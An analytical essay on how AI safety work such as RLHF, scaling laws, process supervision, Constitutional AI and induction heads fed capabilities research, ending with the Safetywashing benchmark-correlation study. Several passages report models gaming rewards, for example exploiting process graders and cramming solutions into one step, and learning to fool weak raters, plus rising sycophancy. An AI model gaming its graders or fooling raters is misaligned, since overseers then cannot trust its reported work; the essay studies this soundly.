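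The InstructGPT experiments offer some evidence against this last point. Raters preferred the full InstructGPT 73% of the time over a version that had only imitated the contractors' answers. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't tell us whether millions of people would have ignored the weaker chatbot. Google and others had also been working towards models that follow instructions, but they trained theirs on public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues retrained GPT-3 on two of these collections, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the retrained models nearly 80% of the time. The other groups' methods therefore served OpenAI's customers less well, though the comparison favoured OpenAI somewhat because it used the kind of prompts on which InstructGPT had trained.

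Christiano also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done something equally good without the earlier RLHF work. The commenter objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so his case didn't show that someone outside the safety community would have done the work anyway. This makes replaceability hard to judge at OpenAI, where many of the likely replacements shared Schulman's concerns. People also disagree about how many weeks sooner more powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT or RLHF.

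### The same people built GPT-3

RLHF needed a capable model to start from, and OpenAI's safety researchers helped to build that too. Their main theoretical contribution was a set of "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. When data and computing power were plentiful, they found that

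L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a fall of 5%. The shape of the network made very little difference.

The 5% fall kept recurring as models grew, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger but using only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this recommendation. The work on scaling laws was therefore capabilities research, whatever the motive behind it.

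GPT-3 followed within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists each contributor's role. Amodei "designed and led the research". Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to decide how large to make it. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, helped build the model and its training system, as did Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the 2019 RLHF experiments. Irving and Christiano are thanked in the acknowledgements for early discussions about scaling.

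The overlap between the two lines of work is easiest to see in the author lists.

| Work | Amodei | Brown | Christiano | Kaplan | Radford | Wu | Ziegler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for games and robots (Christiano and colleagues) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| RLHF on GPT-2 (Ziegler and colleagues) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Scaling laws (Kaplan and colleagues) | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
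| GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues) | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| RLHF for summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |

Amodei and Wu each appear on five of the six papers. Radford, whose own interest was in language models, worked on four, so the overlap extended beyond safety researchers. The work these seven people published in 2019 and 2020 does not separate them into a safety team and a capabilities team.

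In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei gives a safety reason for the scaling, saying that the earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another founder adds that the scaling work belonged to the safety team because its members thought forecasting AI progress would help them persuade others to take safety seriously. Christiano's failed 2017 experiment supports Amodei's explanation, since the language models of the time were too weak for his purposes.

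RLHF was probably not the whole reason. When Fortune (2023) asked Amodei why he had left OpenAI, he described a group who strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that making them safe required something beyond scaling. Someone who held the first belief had plenty of reasons to build a larger model, including to test that belief. Amodei also gave both interviews after starting a company that depends on scaling, so he had an interest in presenting the earlier decision as a safety measure.

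### Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, Kaplan, Brown, McCandlish and several others, and they launched Anthropic the next year. In OpenAI's announcement of his departure, he said the two sides still shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. But To Vima, carrying a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic's founders left because of both safety concerns and rivalry over power and credit. According to The Decoder, Amodei had tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, over the language-model projects.

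Anthropic was open about its interest in capabilities. Its launch statement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, set out a plan to make the research advances needed to "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In March 2022, Amodei described the group's aim at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety" (Future of Life Institute, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, 2022). People who joined Anthropic expecting it to let others build powerful models had misunderstood its plans.

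### Objections to the strategy

Critics within the safety community argue that Amodei and his colleagues behaved as capabilities researchers while describing themselves as safety researchers. They say the damage began with scaling, and cite accounts in which Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to supply, while some of his colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps. OpenAI then published the scaling laws and a description of GPT-3, so its rivals learned that the approach worked and roughly how to copy it. The critics acknowledge that others at OpenAI, notably Radford and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also pushed for larger models.

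OpenAI's safety researchers defended their work at the time partly because they thought that if they did not scale up language models, somebody else soon would. Critics reply that Google invented the Transformer, the type of network GPT models are based on, yet its executives rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. That is a fair point about 2020, but it shows only that Google was slower. It does not show how much longer Google would have waited, and the difference between two years and ten matters to the argument.

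Another defence was that OpenAI could get ahead and use its lead to make the models safe before releasing them. This depended on the company's leaders being willing to wait. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, only weeks after the paper appeared, which Amodei had not intended. The critics seem to be right here, because the plan let safety researchers control how fast the model was built but not when it was sold.

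The researchers also worried about a "hardware overhang". If AI developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, somebody may later use all the accumulated chips at once, and AI would then advance suddenly, leaving no time to adapt. Christiano has said he thinks this effect was real, and that avoiding it probably did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. The critics answer that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so scaling early also increases the hardware available later. They add that a company with no interest in safety could use the same argument. How far early scaling shrinks the overhang depends on how strongly chip production responds to demand, which neither side has quantified.

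Others defend having safety-minded people at the frontier even if it speeds up AI development. They argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the people who build it will be those who worry least, and that this would matter more than a small delay. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has said that many of the critics' factual claims are wrong, including some from journalists' accounts of the company, and says he would have resigned if he shared the critics' view. He did not go through the claims in detail.

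One objection to RLHF itself is that it makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano answers that safety researchers are too few, and too little focused on speed, for their by-products to make up much of the field's progress. He also argues that keeping AI bad at what people want is a strange way to slow it down. Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine to a rater, but points out that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that they need to study models that have learned to fool a weak judge. This reply is convincing for researchers who look for the hidden problems, but less reassuring about a company that has a well-behaved product and no particular reason to look.

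Christiano thinks the critics have a stronger case about language models than about RLHF. In the discussion of his retrospective, he said the main argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train the language models. He considered the best argument that his work had little benefit to be that most of the ideas meant to follow RLHF, such as debate, did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected them to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. On this argument, safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

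### Which kind of drift this was

RLHF meets the test for spillover because OpenAI has described using it in a product that raters liked less without it. The scaling laws are a less natural example because they were a capabilities result from the start, and the safety team produced them on purpose.

The evidence for career drift is thin. Christiano went from engineering back to theory, the opposite of what the critics would predict. Amodei went from leading a safety team to running a company that trains frontier models, but he had already been doing both safety and capabilities work for years. One of Anthropic's founders recalls wanting to help with AI safety in 2016 and hearing from advisers that it would take great skill in decision theory. People at OpenAI thought an engineer could help with safety by doing engineering, which gave the founder a way to contribute. For an engineer in that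 role, building a larger model was safety work, so a count of people who moved from safety to capabilities jobs would not include them.

Topic drift is harder to rule out. A reader who didn't know the projects' dates would probably judge InstructGPT to be closer to capabilities research than the simulated backflip was. But Christiano was already trying RLHF on language models in 2017 and had planned the later steps by then. The later work therefore followed an existing plan, which isn't drift in the usual sense, even if the plan led into capabilities research.

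The plan could still drift toward capabilities research without anyone changing their mind. RLHF and larger models were meant to be the early stages, with amplification and debate to follow. The early stages succeeded and OpenAI turned them into products, while the later ones kept needing better models than anyone had. The team did start on the later stages, in one project training models to summarise whole books, a task where people find it hard to check the result directly. But each delay gave the researchers a stronger reason to want larger models and the company more to sell.

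An education in mainstream machine learning explains little of this. Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years, and Christiano leaned towards theory. Several of Anthropic's founders came from start-ups or other careers. In the founders' recorded conversation, a former physicist remembers AI researchers as wary of ambitious ideas, and another founder jokes that physicists are arrogant enough to have them. Christiano also says that the people who doubted RLHF was practical were mostly in machine learning. The group was mixed, since Amodei had worked on AI at Baidu and Google and Radford was a machine-learning researcher, but the outsiders were at least as keen on scaling as the insiders.

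Whether a team is following a deliberate strategy or drifting without noticing affects how to prevent a repetition. An outside reviewer can catch unnoticed drift by comparing the team's current projects with its original aims. But if a reviewer had asked OpenAI's safety researchers in 2019 why they were training ever larger language models, they could have explained why, and the reviewer would have had to convince them that their reasons were wrong to stop them.

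## Capability uses of scalable oversight, AI feedback and interpretability

RLHF may be unusual. It became the standard example of spillover because it succeeded commercially, and people rarely discuss safety methods that were never used outside safety research. Several later techniques were also used to train more capable models, but safety research contributed very little to some of those models.

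### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about his research at OpenAI, Lightman (2023) gave the example of x² = 4, where a solution can contain wrong steps and still end with the right value of x. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, rewards those wrong steps too. Process supervision rewards the individual steps instead. Safety researchers liked process supervision because it encourages reasoning that people can check. They also worried that a model trained only on results might learn to exploit gaps in how those results are checked. In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising the process.

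*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths. Both led to about the same share of correct final answers, but outcome-based feedback needed fewer labels. Process-based feedback was better at reducing mistakes in the reasoning. On that evidence, process-based feedback would be of little use to a developer who only wanted higher scores.

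*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current grading model rated highly. In smaller experiments, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

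The grading model, or process reward model, learns to predict these labels. It scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 scores 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.56. Raising the last step to 0.99 would raise the score to 0.93. Longer solutions tend to score lower, since ten steps at 0.95 each score only 0.60.

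To test the grader, Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 other problems and used the grader to choose one. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of the problems. A grader trained on final answers scored 72.4%, and taking GPT-4's most common answer scored 69.6%, according to Lightman's talk. Because the two graders had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large process grader in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better. Part of its advantage came from catching solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the failure that had worried safety researchers.

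Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better. They hoped this capability gain would persuade more developers to adopt the method.

This was less clearly a safety project. Lightman introduced his team, MathGen, as working on making language models better at hard reasoning, and turned to alignment only near the end of the talk. However, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, was a co-author, and the paper cites Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument. A capabilities team was probably testing an idea that safety researchers were already promoting, and it published the result 13 months after the Ought essay. The team also had a good reason of its own to try the idea, because OpenAI had been training graders on final answers since 2021 and grading the steps was a natural next experiment.

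Others quickly treated process supervision as a capabilities method. By December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) had listed it among ways to improve a finished model, with a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. Researchers also looked for ways to avoid paying human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one, Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by having a model continue from it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) also automated the labelling, and *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

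OpenAI lists Lightman, Kosaraju and two of their co-authors, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, among the "foundational contributors" to o1, its first reasoning model. All four went on to work on o1, but the list doesn't show whether o1 was trained on step-level grades.

### Strong reasoning without step-level rewards

A developer can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems in maths, coding and logic. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for laying out its responses in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning steps.

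R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The size of the adjustment depended on how many standard deviations an answer's score was from the average. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all get the same format reward, each right answer counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1, which went through several more stages of training, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier.

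DeepSeek tried process rewards and ran into three problems. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to tell whether a given step was correct. The model also learned to exploit the grader, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek still found process graders useful for choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues had tested their grader for that purpose and had deliberately not used it to train GPT-4 further, so the two sets of results are compatible.

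Other researchers had similar trouble. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one model learned to put its entire solution into a single step, because the training formula favoured answers with fewer steps. Adding a reward for verified final answers helped. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit and warns that step-level rewards can encourage long, empty reasoning.

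These results weaken both the safety case for process supervision and the claim that it drove recent progress. Lightman and colleagues considered it inherently safer, but in practice a model can also fool a learned judge of its reasoning. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the kind of problem that rewarding human-approved steps was supposed to prevent. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a positive alignment tax.

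If OpenAI did use process supervision for o1, it may have developed the model sooner as a result. But DeepSeek's result suggests that the delay without process supervision would have been short.

### Constitutional AI and feedback from models

In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested a form of scalable oversight in which a model does part of the supervision. Their earlier assistant dodged controversial questions, and they also wanted one that would explain its objections instead. They wanted people to be able to read the rules it was learning from. Another aim was to change those rules without collecting new human labels each time, which would appeal to any developer.

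Training has two stages. In the first, researchers ask a helpful but unrestricted model for something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model answers, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with different principles. Researchers then train a fresh model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this newly trained model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one in each pair better fits a principle. A preference model is trained on these judgements and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

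Bai and colleagues used only around ten principles, which they admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. People still supplied the judgements of helpfulness, while the AI supplied those of harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful ones trained entirely on human feedback. About three months later, Anthropic released its first Claude assistants, commercial products trained partly with this method. Like RLHF, the method made the product both safer and more pleasant to use.

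Using AI feedback to make a model more helpful is a clearer capability use. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model for helpfulness that was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. In *Constitutional AI*, 25 months earlier, Bai and colleagues had left judging helpfulness to people. DeepSeek used the helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

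By 2026, many researchers were training models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as long-form writing, by having another model grade the answers against a rubric. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge model assesses each one on every criterion, and a formula combines each answer's results into one reward. For example, if a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and clarity 0.2, an accurate, clear but incomplete answer earns 0.7. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also has a model write the criteria, from the viewpoints of several roles, so that experts don't have to supply them.

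*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) notes that the judges tend to prefer longer answers and that the order of the answers can affect their judgements. It has the judge compare answers rather than score each one alone, since relative judgements seem more stable.

With a rubric, as with a constitution, somebody writes down a standard, a model applies it, and the judgement becomes a reward. This resemblance doesn't prove that one came from the other. *Tournament-GRPO* credits the use of models as judges to 2023 papers on evaluating generated text, and DeepSeek took its judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares the method to teachers marking exams. Developers needed a cheap way to compare chatbots whether or not they cared about safety, and a judge good enough for that is also good enough to try as a source of rewards.

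Bai and colleagues also found that models got better at identifying harmful answers as they became more capable, so other developers would soon have had usable AI judges anyway. Constitutional AI probably led developers to train on AI judgements sooner, but the later papers don't show how much sooner.

### Model-written critiques

In 2022, safety researchers at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, hoping the critiques would help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Constitutional AI also used critiques, and models that criticised an answer before rewriting it produced less harmful revisions than models that rewrote it directly.

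The first capability use may have come within a year. Before training their graders, Lightman and colleagues further trained the underlying models on about 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, about 500 million of which were "critiques grading data". They did not measure how much the critiques helped. They left the critiques out when training their smaller models, which still benefited from process supervision, so the critiques were not essential to the main result.

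Critic models have since competed with process reward models. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in the standard benchmarks, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better. Other researchers have built a set of 76,000 examples to train such critics. A critic that catches errors can help a person supervise a model or help the model get more answers right, and a developer can switch between these uses with very few changes.

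Capabilities researchers would almost certainly have come up with self-checking without the safety work on critiques, though that work may have been useful. Asking a model to check its work takes only a sentence in the prompt, and several groups developed ways for models to criticise and revise their own answers to improve their scores. R1-Zero began checking and reconsidering its own reasoning during training, although DeepSeek rewarded only its final answers and format.

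### Induction heads and new architectures

In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. The researchers argued that these components explain much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Critics of open publication often cite this work as interpretability research that helped others build more capable AI.

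Induction heads rely on attention, the part of a Transformer that compares every token in a text with the others. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary, so their computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but in 2022 they were worse than Transformers at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to investigate why. In the induction task, a model sees a special symbol followed by a letter, then many other letters, and has to recall the first letter when the symbol reappears. In associative recall, it reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer "2", the number that followed the earlier "a".

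Attention scored 100% on both tasks, induction and recall. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on induction, and 86% and 78% on recall. Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, to store earlier tokens and compare them with later ones. H3 scored 100% on induction and 99.8% on recall.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text. H3 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 21.0, close to a Transformer's 20.6 and well below the older models' 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer.

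Fu and colleagues said they took the tasks from work on the mechanisms behind Transformers' learning, and they cited the Anthropic paper. Interpretability research helped them find out what was missing, but the design of the layer came from elsewhere. The layer combines existing state space models with ideas from "linear attention", an approximation of attention that needs less computation, and much of its speed comes from adapting a standard signal-processing algorithm to modern chips.

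Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Poli and colleagues extended the induction and recall tasks, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and used them to identify properties of attention worth copying. With 335 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a Transformer but took 20% less computing power to train. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention. In their acknowledgements, Poli and colleagues credited research on the mechanisms of Transformers with helping to make the work possible.

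The debt is real, but some of it is to much older research. *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall to psychological models of memory and to neural networks from 1969, and notes that researchers were testing modern networks on versions of it by 2014. Fu and colleagues could have found a weakness in state space models using associative recall alone, but the induction task made the weakness far more obvious, which may have saved them time.

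Later models seem to weaken an argument that some interpretability researchers made in 2023, that these papers hardly mattered because clever changes to a network's structure rarely survive at large scale. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, went on to co-design Mamba, a state space model whose layer builds on H3's, and Nvidia and IBM have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These layers mainly help models process long texts more efficiently. Mamba drew on many people's ideas, and probably only a small share came from induction heads.

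A broader worry is that capabilities researchers will nearly always be the first to use a discovery about how models work, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. One reply is that another way to improve capabilities adds little if there are already many, whereas alignment has so few routes to progress that a single workable method could be very valuable. H3 fits this reply quite well, since many groups were already looking for more efficient substitutes for attention. The reply is less reassuring when a discovery removes an obstacle that nobody else knows how to get around. Some researchers suggest reducing the risk by studying narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values, rather than trying to understand the whole network, but narrow studies may miss dangers nobody has thought of yet.

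*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an online post about work at AI companies, argues that techniques for inspecting models also help engineers turn them into products. That is plausible, because engineers can fix a fault more easily when they can see its cause. But the post gives no example of a product that improved this way.

### Debate and formal theory

Debate's influence on capabilities is less obvious. In Irving's version, each AI debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a human judge could therefore supervise systems that know more than the judge does. But training a system to win arguments may also make it better at reasoning, or merely better at persuading people.

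Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have used "multi-agent debate" to raise scores on some tests of maths and factual knowledge. Several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own until they largely agree. This method usually leaves out the human judge and the competition between debaters, the features that made debate a safety proposal. It is a weak case of spillover, since researchers would probably have discovered that discussion improves answers without safety work. The safety version has had little known effect on frontier models.

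Formal theory is even further from products. In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published "logical induction", a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The procedure is far too slow for practical use and has no well-known role in training language models. If the institute's later research also had no capability use, that may be because of its policy of secrecy.

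A lack of capability spillover is also not much reason by itself to favor a line of safety research. A theory that nobody can apply to existing models has no such spillover, but it won't make those models safer, at least until someone finds a way to apply it.

### Comparing the cases

The lags in this table run from the safety proposal to the first capability use that is publicly known.

| Technique | First known capability use | Lag | Could others have got there independently? |
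|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | Choosing among maths solutions (Lightman and colleagues) | 13 months | Probably; *DeepSeek-R1* describes similar reasoning gains without it |
| Constitutional AI | Claude, then helpfulness training for R1 | 3 months for Claude, 25 for R1 | Probably, through work on evaluating chatbots |
| Model-written critiques | Maths training data (Lightman and colleagues) | About 1 year | Almost certainly |
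| Induction heads | Diagnostic tasks for H3 (Fu and colleagues) | 9 months | Partly; recall tests are much older |
| Debate | Multi-agent debate, a loose relative | About 5 years | Almost certainly |
| Logical induction | None known | – | – |

The cases show that spillover happens, and that it can happen within a year when a technique is easy to try on existing models. Process supervision and induction heads are well known in this argument partly because capabilities researchers used them, so we can't use the number of uses in the table to estimate what share of all safety research spills over. Adding debate and logical induction makes the selection less one-sided but not representative, because both were chosen for their lack of influence.

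Some capability uses may also be missing, because AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, and some may use safety results without disclosing it. The lags are probably too short on average, because an idea is easier to trace through one citation than through ten years of gradual changes.

To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the techniques before knowing how they were later used. They could, for example, list everything that safety teams published in 2022 and search equally hard for later uses of each result. They would still have to judge how soon capabilities researchers would have found the same things, which they couldn't determine from a list of papers.

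## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability

Tracing a technique's later uses takes years, and the best-known cases are those that spilled over into capabilities research. Benchmark scores are available much sooner, so researchers can use them to check whether an apparent gain in safety is really a gain in general capability. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, an engineer trying to improve her score may drift into capabilities research.

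### Measuring both effects of a method

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring each safety method's effect on general capability as well as on safety. They suggested measuring capability with standard tests, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari game scores. A method should at least improve the balance between safety and capability, but more cautious researchers could look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

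They wanted both measurements because capability has mixed effects on safety. A model that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't reverse, but either could do more damage if someone misused it. They also warned that training a model on people's preferences about everyday tasks tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

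The proposal tests one method at a time, and it works only if the safety measure does measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, tested the measures themselves.

### How to give each model a capabilities score

Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning, and put them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

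They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The set of weights is called the first principal component, and the weighted sum is the model's capabilities score:

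capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1.0 standard deviations above average on one and 0.6 above on the other would score 0.71 × 1.0 + 0.71 × 0.6, or about 1.1.

The capabilities score reduced 12 columns to one number, which accounted for 71% of their variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large chat model, scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

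Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They compared each ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

An invented example with five models shows the calculation.

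| Model | Capability | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 49 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| 4 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 79 | 58 |

The models rank in the same order on Benchmark A as they do on capability, so the rank correlation is 1.0. With 1 as the lowest rank, the models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rank 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 on Benchmark B. The differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, and their squares sum to 26. For five models, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24), which is −0.3.

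A company could raise its score on Benchmark A by training a larger model, then announce this as progress on safety. That wouldn't work reliably on Benchmark B. But five models are too few to show that B is unrelated to capability, since 82 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction. A benchmark that gave out random scores would also often have a weak correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

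A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. Safety scores of 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5 for five increasingly capable models would give a correlation of 1.0, even though the differences are small. Ren and colleagues therefore also considered the slope, which is how steeply the safety score rises with capability.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by looking at tests meant to measure similar things. The maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability is in this range is about as close to general capability as another capability benchmark would be. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low.

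They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could estimate it. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
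| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
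| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Tests within one research area could give opposite results. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic. They were better at handling misleading sentences written to fool older models, but no better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safety training.

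Whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can also depend on its scoring formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

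The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ten of the 22 language tests in the main results had correlations above 0.40, counting WMDP's three parts separately. Without GPQA and QuALITY, the count would be eight of 20. Those two are sets of hard questions that researchers use in scalable-oversight experiments, which might test, for example, whether a person judges answers better with an AI assistant's help. A model's own score on the questions doesn't show whether that help works. Ren and colleagues counter that current tests of scalable oversight don't separate it from capability, and that people increasingly use the term for work on maths scores, including process supervision. Their complaint about how researchers use the term is fair, but it isn't evidence against the oversight experiments themselves.

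### How capability gains come to be called safety

Ren and colleagues describe three processes that produce safetywashing. The first, which they call "safety by association", occurs when people accept work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. With different authors and a slightly different framing, the same paper would pass as ordinary capabilities research. The second is public relations, in which companies under public or regulatory pressure try to appear responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. In the third, researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grant-makers.

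All three are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't measure how common they are. To test for safety by association, someone could remove the authors' names from a sample of papers and ask experts to classify them. Even a strong result wouldn't show topic drift, because a team could have been doing capabilities research under a safety label from the start.

*Safetywashing* does give an example of the public-relations process. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, contains ambiguous questions that a biased model tends to answer with a stereotype. For comparison, its creators also included questions with enough information to answer correctly. Scores on these comparison questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

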